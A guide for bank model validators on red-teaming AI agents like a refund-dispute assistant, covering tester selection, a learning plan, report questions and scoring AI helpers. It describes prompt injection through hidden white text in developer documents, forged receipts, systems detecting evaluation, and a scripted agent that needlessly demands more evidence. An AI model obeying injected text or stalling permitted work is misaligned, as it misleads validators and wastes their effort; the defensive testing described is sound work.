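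A mixed team could sensibly test any system that can pay out money or show private records, while trained validators do the routine retests alone. For a low-risk system, commissioning a short test may be enough. Only a bank with many models could keep a full-time attack team busy. Risk.net found that some model-risk teams look after 25 to 74 models, while one large US bank has between 2,500 and 4,999.

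### Choosing the people

For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events. The interviewees valued expertise in AI, in the field where the system will work, and in the cultures of its users.

Interviewees disagreed on the balance between testing skill and an outsider's perspective. One complained that developers recruit people with no testing skill and then treat the results as valid. Others found that outsiders notice what specialists miss. At a public event, a student asked a model about her small home town in India and got only generalities, which quickly showed the limits of its knowledge. A bank could similarly test its assistant with receipts from small-town shops or in customers' own languages. If the assistant reads these badly, honest customers may lose valid claims, and a forger may discover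 that its checks are weaker on such receipts.

According to Singh and colleagues, testers who know too little about a system don't know where to look, while those who know it too well become complacent and look for familiar faults. Including one tester of each kind on the team is a simple way to guard against both problems.

Contracts can also keep findings from reaching the bank. Singh and colleagues report that contracted testers often chose not to tell the company that hired them about a safety problem, because a confidentiality agreement might then stop them from discussing it in public. A bank has good reasons for confidentiality, but it should state in the contract what testers may publish and when. Most of this evidence concerns harmful text from chatbots rather than fraud, so the advice about culture probably matters less for a refund tool than the advice about contracts.

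### Competence, incentive and influence

Bankers have a standard for critical review called effective challenge, and Nagaraj and Lee apply it to red teams almost unchanged. A red team needs the competence to find jailbreaks, an incentive that does not depend on the people deploying the agent, and enough influence to block the launch.

Validators of the dispute assistant need skills beyond jailbreaking, because the refund tool's code matters as much as the model's replies. Asking them to find the planted weakness is a fair test of those skills and gives stronger evidence than a list of certificates.

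Incentives are easy to get wrong even when the testers are independent. A bank that pays for each finding will get many trivial ones, and testers who want the project manager to hire them again may find few. Nagaraj and Lee want red teams to have the resources and incentives to look for broad attacks that take few resources. Singh and colleagues point out that red teamers differ from auditors, who must be free of any conflict of interest with the client. A red team is supposed to want the client to improve, but it still needs independence of mind.

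Influence may be the hardest to secure. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. One, from an outsourced team, described getting a system to produce false reports of weather disasters. Managers first thought the material might work as a social media promotion, but later angrily ordered the team to stop because, in the tester's words, "They want the blue team to win." (The blue team are the defenders.) More than half of the participants had been red teaming for less than a year, so competence was also in doubt. The tester's account shows a lack of influence from the inside, but 17 interviews, some with people found through other participants, can't show how common such interference is.

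A validator can check for influence before the test by asking who can overrule the team and whether that person must do so in writing.

Nagaraj and Lee add that tests must include realistic cases that nobody has used before, because a system may detect that it is being evaluated. They consider this requirement new to banking. They keep the usual three lines of defence, in which the deploying team owns the agent, an independent group sets the standard for validating it, and internal audit checks both. If validators join a mixed attack team, they should remain in the independent group and leave repairs to the deploying team.

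### A learning plan

A validator who can spare about a day a week could plausibly learn to lead a small test in a year. This is a rough estimate, and someone who already programs will learn faster.

1. **Month 1: work on paper.** Draw the diagram of one real system and write its threat model. Ask a security tester to mark both, and sit in on a meeting where a team agrees the scope of a test.
2. **Months 2 to 4: ordinary software.** Practise on a training website that its makers left vulnerable on purpose. Learn enough programming to follow one request from a web form to a database, then attempt the access-control and code-reading tasks.
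3. **Months 5 and 6: language models and agents.** Build an assistant with two harmless tools. Run a model through AgentDojo's simulated bank, then write an attack that is not in its collection.
4. **Months 7 to 9: supervised testing.** Join a specialist's test and keep its record. Reproduce every finding, and write up one for a developer to judge.
5. **Months 10 to 12: lead a small test.** A specialist reviews the rules before it starts and the record afterwards.

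Validators need to understand conventional software before language models because most of the reliable protection is in the code around the model, and they can't judge a repair without understanding that code. Sinha and colleagues note that cyber teams, like attackers, deal with easy weaknesses before subtle ones.

Someone who will only commission and review tests can stop after the third stage, although reproducing even one finding by hand makes other people's reports much easier to understand. Those who complete all the stages should practice attacking a system every few months, or they will slowly lose the skill.

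### Questions for a test report

A validator who never attacks anything can still learn a lot by questioning the people who did.

1. Which of the losses that the owner ruled out did nobody manage to test?
2. What instructions did the testers receive, word for word?
3. Did they find the weakness that the bank had planted?
4. Which failed attack came closest, and what stopped it? Testers who read the logs will know.
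5. What did they do differently on the last day from the first? If the answer is "nothing", nobody adapted to the defences.
6. Can they repeat a finding while the validator watches? The validator should choose which one.
7. What would they try if they had another ten days?
8. Did anyone ask them to stop early, narrow the scope or soften a finding?

There is now good evidence for requesting red-teaming instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that the instructions differed along 13 dimensions, from their length to whether they defined harm. They then rewrote five sets of instructions from real exercises into 45 versions. The same automated attacker, using the same method throughout, made 100 attacks with each version on each of five models, 22,500 in all.

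The wording of the instructions still changed the success rate. Instructions that named either a broad kind of harm or one very specific harm led to more successes than those in between. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they explicitly defined the harm. Feffer and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret the results without seeing the instructions. All the attackers were language models, so people might respond differently to the same wording.

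Suppose last year's testers of the dispute assistant got a page of instructions with three sample receipts, and this year's got only a formal definition of fraud. If the testers' success rate fell from 6% to 3%, the change in instructions could be the cause, rather than any improvement in the assistant. The validator should ask for a small rerun with last year's instructions.

### What AI assistants can do for validators

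A language model can explain unfamiliar code, search a long log for odd tool calls, or draft 50 variations of a forged receipt. It is harder to establish whether it makes a validator better at finding faults. Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026), in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, points out that comparing results before and after a bank introduces an agent is misleading, because the bank usually also organizes its records and automates its routine tests. If the new process finds more faults than the old manual one, the agent gets credit for work that ordinary software did.

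Validators first build a fixed workflow with mandatory tests and no language model, then add one task for the agent. They credit the agent with a detection only when it finds a fault that the workflow did not report.

Ahmadi Achachlouei tried the scoring on six versions of an invented credit model with five faults between them. The fixed tests reported three of the faults. The trial scored five scripted sets of answers, each imitating a type of behaviour, rather than real agents.

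| Behaviour | Faults found, out of 5 | Faults beyond the fixed tests, out of 2 | Other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly | 5 | 2 | None |
| Repeats what the fixed tests reported | 3 | 0 | None |
| Asks for more evidence every time | 3 | 0 | 12 unnecessary actions |
| Reports harmless differences as defects | 3 | 0 | 9 false alarms from 14 harmless details |
| Believes the developer | 3 | 0 | Accepted all 3 false statements |

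None of the last four found anything new, and two of them would waste much of a validator's time. All four still score equally well on the usual measure, with three faults out of five.

One of the two faults that the fixed tests missed was in a developer's note that called the model's accuracy acceptable, even though 45 borrowers in one group had defaulted when the model predicted 20. Once someone has spotted a fault like this, a simple program can check every group for it. Ahmadi Achachlouei would add that check to the fixed workflow, credit the agent with the discovery, and expect the agent to find something else next time.

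The agent also has to pay for itself. The hours it must save on each validation are

> break-even hours = (set-up cost ÷ number of validations + other cost per validation) ÷ cost of a staff hour

If set-up costs $100,000, other costs are $100 per validation and staff cost $150 an hour, a bank that does ten validations has to save about 67 hours on each to break even. With 50 validations, it has to save 14 hours on each. Time people spend checking the agent's work counts against the saving.

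No real agent has been through this test yet, so it is unknown whether one would help. Banks seem cautious for now. Risk.net reports that many are automating their tests of generative AI, but that few let a language model's judgement lead to approval without a person involved.

An assistant that reads developers' documents has the same weakness as one that reads receipts. The developer writes the documents, wants the model approved and knows that software will read them. A line of white text in an appendix could instruct the assistant to treat the accuracy section as already checked. An honest developer could include such a line unknowingly by copying a page from a supplier. The assistant can also be misled without a hidden instruction if it accepts what it reads without checking, as the last row of the table shows.

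Under Ahmadi Achachlouei's rule, an agent must treat developers' records as evidence and never as instructions. The agent may read them and propose findings or tests, but it cannot set a finding's severity, close a finding or approve a model. In a sample specification, the agent has one tool for reading and one for submitting proposals, and each run is limited to 16 tool calls and $5. No software enforces those limits yet, so a bank that adopted them would have to build and test the enforcement.

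Validators can begin by testing their own system. They add a false but confidently worded claim to a copy of a developer's document, such as that the fraud model performs equally well for every type of merchant, and leave the contrary figures in the data. If the assistant's draft repeats the claim unchallenged, the system has a weakness.
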